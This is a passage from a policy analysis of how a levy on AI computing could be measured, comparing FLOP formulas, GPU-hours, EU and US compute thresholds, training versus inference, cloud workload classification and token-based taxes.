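A less obvious problem with the hardware method is that model FLOP utilisation is itself calculated from the formula. Nvidia's instructions multiply the operations in the model by the number of examples, then divide by the time, the number of chips and the peak rate. Multiplying the result by the time, the chips and the peak returns the original count. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and look for disagreement, but a developer that understated its tokens would also understate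 its utilisation, so the two estimates would still agree. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the utilisation is plausible. The auditor ought to question a claim of 5% for a large training run, but probably wouldn't question a false claim of 30% for a run that reached 40%.

### Operations performed and operations counted

The chips may carry out more operations than the formula counts. During the forward pass, a chip produces intermediate results that it needs again in the backward pass. If they don't fit in memory, the software can discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter, for a total of eight. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes the training-time formula for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, which uses 8 instead of 6, probably because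 it counts this repeated pass.

Meta arranged its training to avoid this recomputation on texts of about 8,000 tokens. With full recomputation, the run would have taken about 5.05 × 10^25 operations, and a levy on operations performed would have risen from $607,000 to $809,000 for the same trained model. The extra charge would fall on developers whose chips have less memory, which are often older chips. The Commission excludes recomputation from its count, and a levy should exclude it too.

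Better algorithms reduce the number of operations performed. Some methods of multiplying matrices need fewer multiplications than the ordinary one, and chips can skip parts of a calculation whose result is zero or irrelevant. Attention is a small example. Nvidia gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for each text of 8,192 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, or 4.13 × 10^25 for the whole run. This is slightly above the detailed count, apparently because it includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use and good software mostly skips.

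More radical changes could make the factor 6 meaningless. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that its factor could be as low as 0.16, but they get this number by dividing 6 by BitNet's roughly 38-fold energy saving, so it reflects electricity use more than arithmetic. Some of BitNet's remaining operations may involve whole numbers, which California's law counts but the AI Act does not, because it counts only floating-point operations.

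A levy on the formula's count is therefore a charge on the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. It is stable because developers cannot lower the bill by rearranging the arithmetic. It treats 8-bit and 16-bit work alike, as the Commission requires, whereas under an hourly levy a developer that switches to 8 bits can finish sooner and owe less. But the number of parameters and tokens may be trade secrets, which is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation.

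The hardware method also has a weakness as a tax base, because the utilisation figure usually comes from the developer, which would pay less by understating it. The authority can obtain the other inputs (the number of chips, the hours and the peak rate) from a cloud provider and a chip maker. If it knew the hours for Llama 3.1 405B but not the utilisation, and assumed a range of 20% to 60%, it would estimate between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 operations. It could avoid disputes over utilisation by fixing one rate for everyone, say 35%, but it would then in effect be charging for hours multiplied by peak rate, which is the same base as the weighted GPU-hour.

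### What existing rules count as training

The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold for training compute, though for a purpose other than taxation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The notification is due within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Because companies plan large runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before pretraining starts.

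Under the EU's guidance on its AI Act, developers can report training compute with modest precision. They give the total to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. In the developer's "best judgement", the estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act itself means.

The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Joint Research Centre study, which doesn't represent the Commission's position, starts from a narrower rule, which is to count the computing that updates the final model's parameters or depends on the model's current state. The differences between the two rules would matter to a taxpayer.

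| Computing | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and the developer's own fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a separate model that teaches this one | Leave out | Leave out |
| Producing private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Merging several trained models | Count the training of all of them | Count a shared base once, then add each model's own training |
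| Building existing models into a mixture of experts | Count the training of all of them | Count only the largest |

The difference shown in the last row can change the total tenfold. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26 operations and the study's gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could let a developer hide operations by adding many slightly smaller models to a large one, though they know of no evidence that this would become common.

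California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold, and its duties begin in January 2027. Neither law prescribes an estimation method or a margin of error. Any sensible calculation would put Llama 3.1 405B well below the threshold, but assuming 100% utilisation would put it above.

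The EU threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review it that year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 so that regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

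### Failed runs, later fine-tuning and merged models

These rules measure the computing that went into a finished model, but a levy has to measure the computing a company used. The two totals differ most when training goes wrong. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 8 × 10^24 operations, starts again from scratch and completes a model with 3 × 10^25. The Commission's rule probably excludes the first attempt, because it contributed nothing to the finished model except what the staff learned. A levy based on that rule would miss 21% of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations the chips performed.

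Exempting failed runs would also give developers a reason to label more runs as failures. An early run was the first stage of the final model, rather than an experiment, if the developer reused its parameters, but an outsider would struggle to establish that. DeepSeek's official total of 2.788 million GPU-hours excludes earlier research and the smaller experiments that led to the design. DeepSeek disclosed this exclusion but didn't report how many hours it left out. An hourly levy would include those hours automatically.

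Smaller failures often interrupt training. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, most of them from hardware faults. After an interruption, the developer reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the training done since that save. The formula leaves out the repeated work because it counts each training token once. This seems fair, since it would be odd to charge a company more because its chips broke down.

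Fine-tuning raises the question of who owes the levy. When another company modifies a model, the Commission generally treats it as the developer of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. A modification could use as much computing as all of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and still fall just below that level.

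The cutoff makes sense for deciding who must write safety documentation, but it would be far too large as a tax exemption. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach it, so nearly all fine-tuning by other companies would go untaxed.

Charging the levy on each new model's cumulative total would create the opposite problem. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and five companies each fine-tune a copy with 10^24. Together they perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations, but if the levy applied to all six cumulative totals, the base model's training would count six times and they would be charged for 1.85 × 10^26. A levy should charge only for the operations each company adds. Merged models need no special treatment under that rule, because the companies have already paid the levy on training the original models, and averaging the parameters of finished models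 takes almost no computing.

Charging for additions also avoids having to decide when a run ends. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes a separate "training run" harder to identify. If the taxable event were the completion of a run, a developer that kept updating its model could postpone payment for years. Monthly or quarterly returns, each covering the training operations in that period, would prevent this.

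### A run split between companies

Two companies can split a training run. One trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and passes the parameters to the other, which adds another 9 × 10^24. Neither company reaches the 10^25 threshold alone, but the EU rules still appear to apply to the resulting model. The second company used more than a third of the original amount, so the Commission would regard it as a developer in its own right, and the earlier training counts towards its cumulative total of 1.8 × 10^25. To calculate that total, the second company has to obtain or estimate the first company's figure.

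California's rule may be easier to avoid. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing it has itself used or intends to use. If two independent companies each supplied 6 × 10^25 operations, the model's total training would exceed 10^26 operations, but each company could argue that it had not trained a frontier model under the law. Officials would presumably reject that argument if the companies had planned the whole run together.

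Companies can also train one model at the same time, as a consortium. The Commission usually considers the coordinator the developer, although it allows for treating the whole consortium as the developer. A levy could charge each member for its own share. The formula gives only one total for the model, so the members would have to divide it, most easily in proportion to their weighted GPU-hours.

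If the levy applies from the first operation and at a single rate, companies save nothing by splitting a run, because their shares add up to the same total and they owe the same amount between them. Splitting reduces what they owe only when the law exempts runs below a certain size.

### Why a threshold tolerates more error than a charge

A 30% margin of error works reasonably well for a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is far enough above 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek-V3 far enough below, that a 30% error can't change the status of either. The error can affect the outcome only for models whose true total lies between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission can look at those cases more closely, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the threshold.

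With a charge per operation, any error in a developer's reported total changes its bill. The Commission's 30% margin allows a true total of 100 to be reported as anything from 77 to 143, because 100 is 30% above 77 and 30% below 143. Two developers that had done identical work could both comply, and one would owe 86% more than the other. In practice most would learn to report near the bottom of that range, which would reduce revenue by up to 23%. The authority could raise the rate to compensate, but developers that reported accurately would then be paying for those that under-reported. Rounding to two significant figures matters less, because the error is at most 5%.

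A tax law would therefore need to replace the developer's best judgement with a fixed procedure. It could specify the formula, the use of active parameters, the counting of tokens on every pass and a standard correction for attention. Little would be left to interpret, so the remaining errors would come mainly from false reports. Erben and colleagues instead propose taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that leans towards the lower one. This would be a poor choice for a levy, because a developer could reduce its bill by understating either figure.

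Thresholds also encourage developers to keep training runs just below them. The next table shows the levy on four runs if it applied to all training, only to runs above 10^25 operations, or only to the part of each run above 10^25.

| Run | Operations | All training | Whole run, if above 10^25 | Only the part above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.29 × 10^24 | $52,600 | $0 | $0 |
| Just below the threshold | 9.9 × 10^24 | $158,400 | $0 | $0 |
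| Just above the threshold | 1.01 × 10^25 | $161,600 | $161,600 | $1,600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | $607,000 | $607,000 | $447,000 |

Under the second design, a 2% increase in training would raise the bill from nothing to $161,600. The Commission's margin would make the bill easier to avoid, because a developer could perform almost 1.3 × 10^25 operations and report exactly 10^25. Charging only for operations above 10^25 would remove the jump, but a developer could still train ten models of 9 × 10^24 operations each and owe nothing, while another with a single run of 3 × 10^25 would pay $320,000.

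The levy alone would probably not persuade many companies to train a smaller model. At the pace of the two worked examples, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 8 million GPU-hours and costs around $16 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A levy of $160,000 would add about 1%. The safety duties that come with the AI Act's threshold give developers a stronger reason to stay below it, and a levy with the same threshold would lose revenue whenever they did.

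A levy tied to a safety threshold would also lose revenue whenever regulators raised the threshold for reasons unrelated to the levy. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, and regulators with a fixed staff will want to raise the threshold as more models cross it. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, none of the four runs in the table would owe anything. An annual allowance for each company, like the one for GPU-hours, would spare small developers without depending on a safety threshold, and a company would gain nothing by dividing its work into smaller runs.

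## Whether inference should count as well as training

Existing legal thresholds count training operations because their purpose is oversight. A levy is meant to raise money, so it could cover inference as well. Governments could charge for training only, for inference only, or for all AI computing. The choice would affect how much the levy raises and whether anyone has to establish what a chip was used for in a given hour.

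### How AI computing divides

Developers rarely publish how they use their chips. Most current figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, based on company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D), which covers training and the experiments that lead up to it. R&D took a larger share in 2024.

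Most R&D computing goes to experiments and other preparatory work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the final training runs of their released models. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

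| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models that the companies never released, and other research.

These shares are rough. Denain and Wu converted estimates of each model's training operations to dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The article also gives two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

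The figures measure spending. Chips tend to be less busy during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. This difference matters less for a levy on GPU-hours, because a rented chip costs the same whether or not it is busy.

If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, as they did in 2024, they made up about 5% of the company's total computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The table applies the illustrative charge of two cents per weighted GPU-hour to a fleet of that size over a full year.

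| What the levy covers | Share of computing | Annual levy on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 5% | $15 million |
| All R&D | 50% | $153 million |
| Inference | 50% | $153 million |
| All AI computing | 100% | $305 million |

The size of the fleet is uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% interval would put the last figure between $219 million and $383 million. The even split between R&D and inference is less certain still, partly because cloud companies also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether the computing behind those sales belongs to the developer, and follows each company's accounting. Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI therefore seems to leave this computing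 out, and including it would raise the share of inference.

Company accounts don't yet settle whether a levy should count inference as well as training. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus shows compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. A compute total like this combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of building the next model.

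### A levy on training only

A levy on training would have few payers. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the EU's rules may already require the developer to estimate the run's size. An authority with a small staff could examine each large run.

A levy on training alone would have a small base. If developers completed 20 runs a year of 10^26 operations each, they would owe $32 million in total at the earlier rate of $16,000 per 10^24 operations. That is less than the $50 million that Curl gives as the lowest cost of an agency that enforces standards. Runs five times as large would bring in $160 million, but the agency's budget would depend on when a handful of companies decided to train.

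In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an article for the Tax Policy Center in Washington, Gordon and Patel add that the base of a tax on training shrinks as training becomes more efficient. So far, though, developers have used the savings to train larger models, and training runs have kept growing. A more serious threat to the base is that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and a levy on training would not cover that computing.

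The authority could make up for a small base with a higher rate. It would have to charge 40 cents an hour on final training runs, which make up 5% of the hours, to raise as much as two cents on every hour would. That is about 13% of a $3 hourly rental, and at that rate companies would have good reason to argue about what counts as a final run. Extending the levy to all R&D would lower the rate to four cents, but the law would then have to separate research from everything else a developer does.

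### A levy on inference only

Inference continues for as long as people use a model, so a levy on it would raise money every month. The base is also growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be rising much faster than supply.

An hourly charge would capture only part of the growth in AI agents' work, because it would rise only with the amount of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

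*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* makes the fullest case for charging inference alone. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI at the point of sale, so that a country whose people use AI collects revenue even if it has no data centres. They would tax only final consumption, which leaves the incentive to invest in AI development largely intact. The argument about location matters less for an international levy, since all the money goes to one agency. But where the levy is charged still affects which countries contribute, and governments would certainly negotiate over that.

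A charge on sales would miss everything a developer does before it sells anything. If a company trained a powerful model and kept it for internal use, it would pay nothing towards the agency, even though the agency's inspectors might be more interested in that model than in any other. One reply is that developers have to recover their research costs from customers eventually, so a levy on sales also taxes research, with a delay. That is true of a company with a successful product, but not of a state laboratory or a company that uses its models only for its own work. Irwin and colleagues would accept a hybrid that includes a tax on operations, which would cover these cases but would also bring training back into the levy.

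Gordon and Patel object that a tax on each use of a model falls on productive and wasteful users alike, and that its cost spreads through the economy because other businesses use AI to make their own products. Irwin and colleagues would avoid much of this by exempting sales from one business to another. But the seller would then have to establish whether each buyer was a final consumer, which can't be determined from the chips. With a charge of less than 1% of the rental price, the savings from the exemption would hardly justify the administrative work.

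### A levy on all AI computing

If every hour on the listed chips counts at the same rate, nobody has to separate training from inference, and the levy gives developers no reason to shift computing from one to the other. A levy on training alone would favour smaller models that reason for longer, while a levy on inference alone would favour more training to save computing later. Governments that want money for an agency have no obvious reason to encourage either change.

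Counting inference would also extend the levy to many more companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half. At two cents an hour, those five developers would owe about $1.1 billion a year on Epoch AI's median estimates, and the worldwide total would be between $2 billion and $3 billion. Both figures assume that the levy is collected on every chip, but the authority couldn't reach them all.

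The drawback of a uniform charge is that it taxes failed experiments and university research on making models safer at the same hourly rate as profitable products. Gordon and Patel warn that a tax on training compute discourages the work that makes models better. The strength of this objection depends on the rate. At two cents on a $3 hour, a research budget of $10 million would buy about $66,000 less computing, and an annual allowance would exempt small laboratories. The objection would be much harder to dismiss if governments later raised the rate to ten or twenty times that level.

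### Work that is both

Charging training and inference differently requires a legal definition that separates them. At least three are possible, based on whether the chips are changing a model's parameters, whether the work contributes to a new model, or whether the developer sells the output. All three count a plain pretraining run as training, but they classify a growing amount of other work differently.

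| Work | Changes parameters | Contributes to a new model | Sold to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | No | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Producing synthetic data in-house | No | Yes | No |
| Buying another model's output to train on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long reasoning for a customer | No | No | Yes |
| Agents doing the developer's own research | No | Yes | No |

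In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, software or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer trains on every token, generation accounts for about a quarter of the total operations.

When a model is trained on answers it generates, generation takes a larger share of the chips' time than of their operations, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose the chips run at 5% of their peak rate while generating and 30% while updating the model's parameters. If generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, it takes two-thirds of the GPU-hours. If the developer discards three in four answers before updating, generation rises to 57% of the operations and 89% of the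 hours. An hourly levy that covered only parameter updates would miss most of such a run. The European Commission's rule for what counts toward its compute threshold seems to include generation.

Generating synthetic data for later training uses the same software and chips as answering customers. The Commission and Erben and colleagues already disagree about when to count it, and a levy that borrowed either definition would face the same dispute. The data may also come from someone else's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. MiniMax was collecting training data, but the chips that ran Claude were performing inference for a user.

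Many models now write many intermediate steps before they answer. This is inference under any of the definitions, but it does some of the work that training used to do. Llama 3.1 405B would use as many operations for inference as for training after generating about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as Meta trained it on. A service with a billion users would reach that total after about 94 answers per user if each answer were 500 tokens, or after two or three if each took 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

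A developer can use its own models as research agents that write code, design experiments and analyse the results. The experiments may be training runs, but the agents run as inference, and using them involves no sale and changes no parameters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve their own successors. If developers succeed in this, a large part of their R&D will look like ordinary use of a finished model. The same server may even process an employee's request and a customer's in one batch, and no measurement of the chip could then show how much of its time to assign to each.

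### How a provider might tell training from inference

A cloud provider can't normally read its customers' code or data, but it can see how many chips a customer has rented, how they are connected, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. *Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term "workload classification" for trying to infer the type of work from such evidence.

Traffic between chips is probably the most informative signal for telling training from inference. In a large training run, each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips then exchange results so that they all continue from the same parameters. This produces regular bursts of traffic across the whole cluster. For inference, the operator usually runs many separate copies of the model, each on one server or a small group, and the copies exchange little with each other. They exchange a constant stream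 of small messages with users on the internet, whereas a training cluster communicates little with the outside.

A training run draws fairly constant power, with short dips when its chips exchange data and longer ones after a fault. The power used for inference rises and falls with customer demand over the day, although an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work.

Training uses memory differently from inference because it has to store intermediate results and the records that guide each update, as well as the parameters. When a model generates text, memory traffic is heavy and the arithmetic units are partly idle. Job length also helps distinguish the two, since a pretraining run occupies a fixed set of chips for weeks and then ends, while an inference service runs indefinitely on a changing number of chips.

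These signals are less clear in the mixed cases. Producing synthetic data in bulk uses power steadily and involves little outside traffic, as training does, but it lacks training's bursts of traffic across the cluster. Reinforcement learning alternates between the training and inference patterns or runs both at once on different chips.

A cruder test uses only the size and duration of the rental. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate, the figure is closer to 38,000. Either way, a provider has few customers of that size. The test can rule out training on that scale for everyone else, but it can't show that a customer who rents enough chips is using them for training, since running a popular AI service takes just as many.

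The paper suggests that customers declare what they intend to run, that the provider's software compare the declaration with the signals, and that staff follow up doubtful cases. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such signals already to improve their services. What they can collect depends on the contract. A customer who rents bare machines runs all the software, and the provider controls only the network.

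### How accurate the classifiers are

In the best-known result, classifiers identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model architectures a job was using, but they did not distinguish training from inference. Researchers trained the classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites similar accuracy for other kinds of high-performance computing, in some cases from power draw alone.

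These results show that a job leaves a recognisable trace in the measurements, but they don't include an error rate for separating training from inference. The paper's judgement that providers could "likely" detect large-scale pretraining and inference is based on the signals available, not on a trial with commercial customers.

Heim and colleagues also give reasons to expect lower accuracy in practice. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and on only a few hardware configurations, while commercial fleets vary much more. Forlini describes software that Anthropic uses to assign its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at several cloud companies. A classifier might therefore need separate training data for each kind of chip, and each provider would see only part of the work. The traces also change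 as developers adopt new algorithms, so providers would have to keep retraining the classifiers.

Even 95% might not be good enough for a levy. Heim and colleagues were thinking of reports to a safety regulator, where a false alarm could have serious consequences for the customer. A tax authority can correct a mistake with a refund, but it would need evidence that would hold up on appeal, and "the pattern of traffic resembled training" is weak evidence against a developer's own records.

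### When the customer has a reason to disguise the work

The 95% figure from the Supercloud tests can't support a tax with two rates, because the jobs in those tests came from people with nothing to gain by hiding them. A developer taxed at a higher rate on training than on inference would have a reason to disguise its training. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that customers may change the pattern of their computing to avoid recognition, and lists methods that withstand this among the problems still to be solved.

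Disguising training as inference generally makes the computing less efficient. The paper suggests that for training runs worth tens of millions of dollars, the loss might be large enough to deter many customers. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and the levy on training is two cents per hour higher than on inference, a disguise that slows the work by more than 0.7% costs more than it saves. If the difference is 40 cents, the break-even point rises to about 13%, and much more elaborate disguises would save money.

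A developer can label the generation of answers during reinforcement learning as inference without changing its training or losing efficiency, and under some definitions the label would be correct. I expect most of the lost revenue to come from favourable readings of the law, which no classifier can prevent.

### What a misclassified share does to revenue

Suppose a developer uses a billion weighted GPU-hours in a year, half of them for training. That is equivalent to about 114,000 H100s in constant use. The table compares three pairs of rates, each of which should raise $20 million, and shows what happens when some training hours are wrongly counted as inference.

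| Rate for training / inference | Correct levy | 10% of training hours misclassified | 40% misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents / 2 cents | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 3 cents / 1 cent | $20 million | $19 million | $16 million |
| 4 cents / nothing | $20 million | $18 million | $12 million |

The loss equals the number of misclassified hours times the difference between the rates. A share of 40% is plausible for a developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning, because much of the time goes to generating answers.

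Honest errors can also distort the bill when one use is much larger than the other. Take the same billion hours, at three cents for training and one cent for inference, but with only 10% spent on training. The correct levy is $12 million. If a classifier mislabels 5% of each type, 5 million training hours are charged at the inference rate, which lowers the bill by $100,000, and 45 million inference hours are charged at the training rate, which raises it by $900,000. The bill comes to $12.8 million, almost 7% too high. The developer would presumably appeal only the errors that raised its bill.

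A single rate for training and inference avoids these problems and is the better choice if the levy is meant only to raise money. If governments agreed on a lower rate for inference, they could charge the higher rate by default and require the developer to prove that it qualifies for the lower one. This would be easiest to prove for hours when a cloud company serves the developer's model to the cloud company's own customers. Epoch AI notes that developers may lack operational control over this capacity and be unable to move it to research, so the cloud company could confirm how it was used without classifying anything.

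## Tokens as the unit for model use

Customers who send text to a trained model usually pay by the token, so sellers already count the tokens behind much of the world's inference. A levy could charge for those tokens instead of chip time. It would miss most training, which produces no customer bill, so governments that wanted to cover both training and inference would need a second unit. Tokens have still attracted a lot of political interest, and a bill now in the US House of Representatives would tax them.

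### What a token measures

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Sellers count the tokens the customer sends (input) and the tokens the model generates (output). They quote prices in dollars per million tokens and usually charge more for output. Many discount input the model has processed recently and jobs that can wait, so a single model can have several prices.

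The amount of computing per token varies by model. At two operations per active parameter, Llama 3.1 405B performs about 8.1 × 10^11 operations for each token and DeepSeek-V3 about 7.4 × 10^10. At the illustrative rate of $16,000 per 10^24 operations, the levy on a million tokens would be about 1.3 cents for Llama and 0.12 cents for DeepSeek. A flat charge per token would be the same for both models, although Llama uses about 11 times as much computing.

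Tokens also suit some kinds of AI better than others. Sellers often price images individually and video by the second, and the chips in a self-driving car perform inference without anyone selling tokens.

### A surcharge at the point of sale

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Irwin and colleagues propose charging AI companies a percentage of what they bill for tokens. At a 10% rate, a company that bills a customer $10 for tokens would pay the government $1. Only companies with revenue above a set threshold would pay.

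The cloud provider would run the model on the AI company's behalf, collect the billed token counts, calculate the tax and report it to the government. It would check the counts in up to three audit stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed.

1. In a black-box audit, the compute provider checks the count without seeing how the model works. It keeps its own logs of token use, and the tax authority compares them with what the AI company reported.

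2. If that fails, the provider applies a standard rate, or "norm", based on the average number of tokens that this type of model uses each time it runs. An independent commission would keep the rates up to date, with separate rates for different languages.

3. In a white-box audit, the AI company has to show outside auditors how it generates its output, so that they can confirm the count directly.

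Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved problems and that a token tax would need white-box audits today. They had intended these audits only as a backstop, because companies regard the inner workings of their models as trade secrets. Their "high" rating for the auditability of token taxes therefore depends on either unfinished research or access that companies will resist. They also concede that a tax on operations may be easier to audit.

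The standard rate has a further weakness. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway, which taxes crude oil using a norm price so that an oil company cannot lower its tax by selling cheaply to an affiliate. Meters still count the barrels, whereas a norm for tokens would replace the count itself. Suppose the norm is 2,000 tokens per answer, and the authority applies it only to companies that report less. A company whose model uses 20,000 tokens could report 2,000 and pay a tenth of what it owes, while one whose model uses 500 would pay four times what it owes.

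Ordinary bookkeeping would provide much of the check on tokens that customers buy. Irwin and colleagues worry about a company that overcharges its users while reporting too few tokens to the government. A tax inspector could catch this by comparing the company's reports with invoices from a few large customers. The technical audits matter more for a charge on the number of tokens, and for use that nobody pays for.

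### When a model becomes twice as efficient

The paper's main argument for charging by token rather than by operation is that a levy on operations falls as models become more efficient, even if their output is just as valuable. Suppose a model needs F operations to write the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the developer then halves the operations needed for the same 1,000 tokens. A levy on operations would fall by half, although the code is worth as much as before and replaces as much human work. A levy on tokens would stay the same. For Llama 3.1 405B, F is about 8.1 × 10^14, so the operations levy on a million such websites would fall from about $13 to $6.50.

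The argument holds for a fixed sum per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price. If competition forces the developer to pass the saving on to customers, the price halves, and so does the tax. The number of tokens per job can also change. The table shows how the charge on one job would change under each design.

| Change | Charge per operation | Fixed sum per token | Percentage of price |
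|---|---|---|---|
| Half the operations per token, same price | Halves | Same | Same |
| Half the operations per token, half the price | Halves | Same | Halves |
| Half as many tokens for the job, same price per token | Halves | Halves | Halves |
| Ten times as many tokens because the model reasons longer, same price per token | Tenfold | Tenfold | Tenfold |
| The seller bills in units twice as large, at twice the price | Same | Halves | Same |

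A token charge measures the value of AI work consistently only while models use about the same number of tokens for the same job. They no longer do, because their reasoning has become longer.

Even where the argument holds, it gives little reason to fund an agency by charging for tokens. Irwin and colleagues want to replace the wage taxes lost when workers are displaced, so they need a charge that follows the value of the work. An agency needs to cover its costs, and its inspectors' workload probably depends more on how much advanced computing exists than on how many tokens it produces. Efficiency gains haven't shrunk the computing base so far. Epoch AI's estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year implies that a levy on weighted GPU-hours would have raised more money at an unchanged rate.

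If the base shrank, governments could raise the rate. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Representative Greg Casar of Texas points to the Universal Service Fund, through which American telephone companies must subsidise service for low-income households. Officials adjust its fee every quarter so that it brings in what the fund needs. An agency with an approved budget could adjust the levy's rate each year in the same way, whatever unit the levy used.

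### Why equal texts give unequal counts

Companies use different tokenizers, so the same text can produce different token counts. Meta's paper "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. The same English text would therefore have about 20% fewer tokens with Llama 3, and a flat charge per token would raise about 20% less from it.

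A tax on tokens would encourage developers to choose tokenizers that produce fewer of them. Irwin and colleagues aren't very concerned about this, because it would save energy. Their reasoning holds when the model itself reads fewer tokens, since it then does less computing. But a seller could also redefine the unit on its price list without changing the model, which would save no energy. The authority could prevent this by making every seller count with the same reference tokenizer, though sellers would then have to run it on every exchange.

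Differences between languages are much larger. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising a critique by David Friedman, a text takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some languages with little training data. If the levy were 50 cents per million tokens, the levy on a text that takes a million tokens in English would be 50 cents in English, $1 to $1.50 in Mandarin, and $5 to $7.50 in the languages that take the most tokens.

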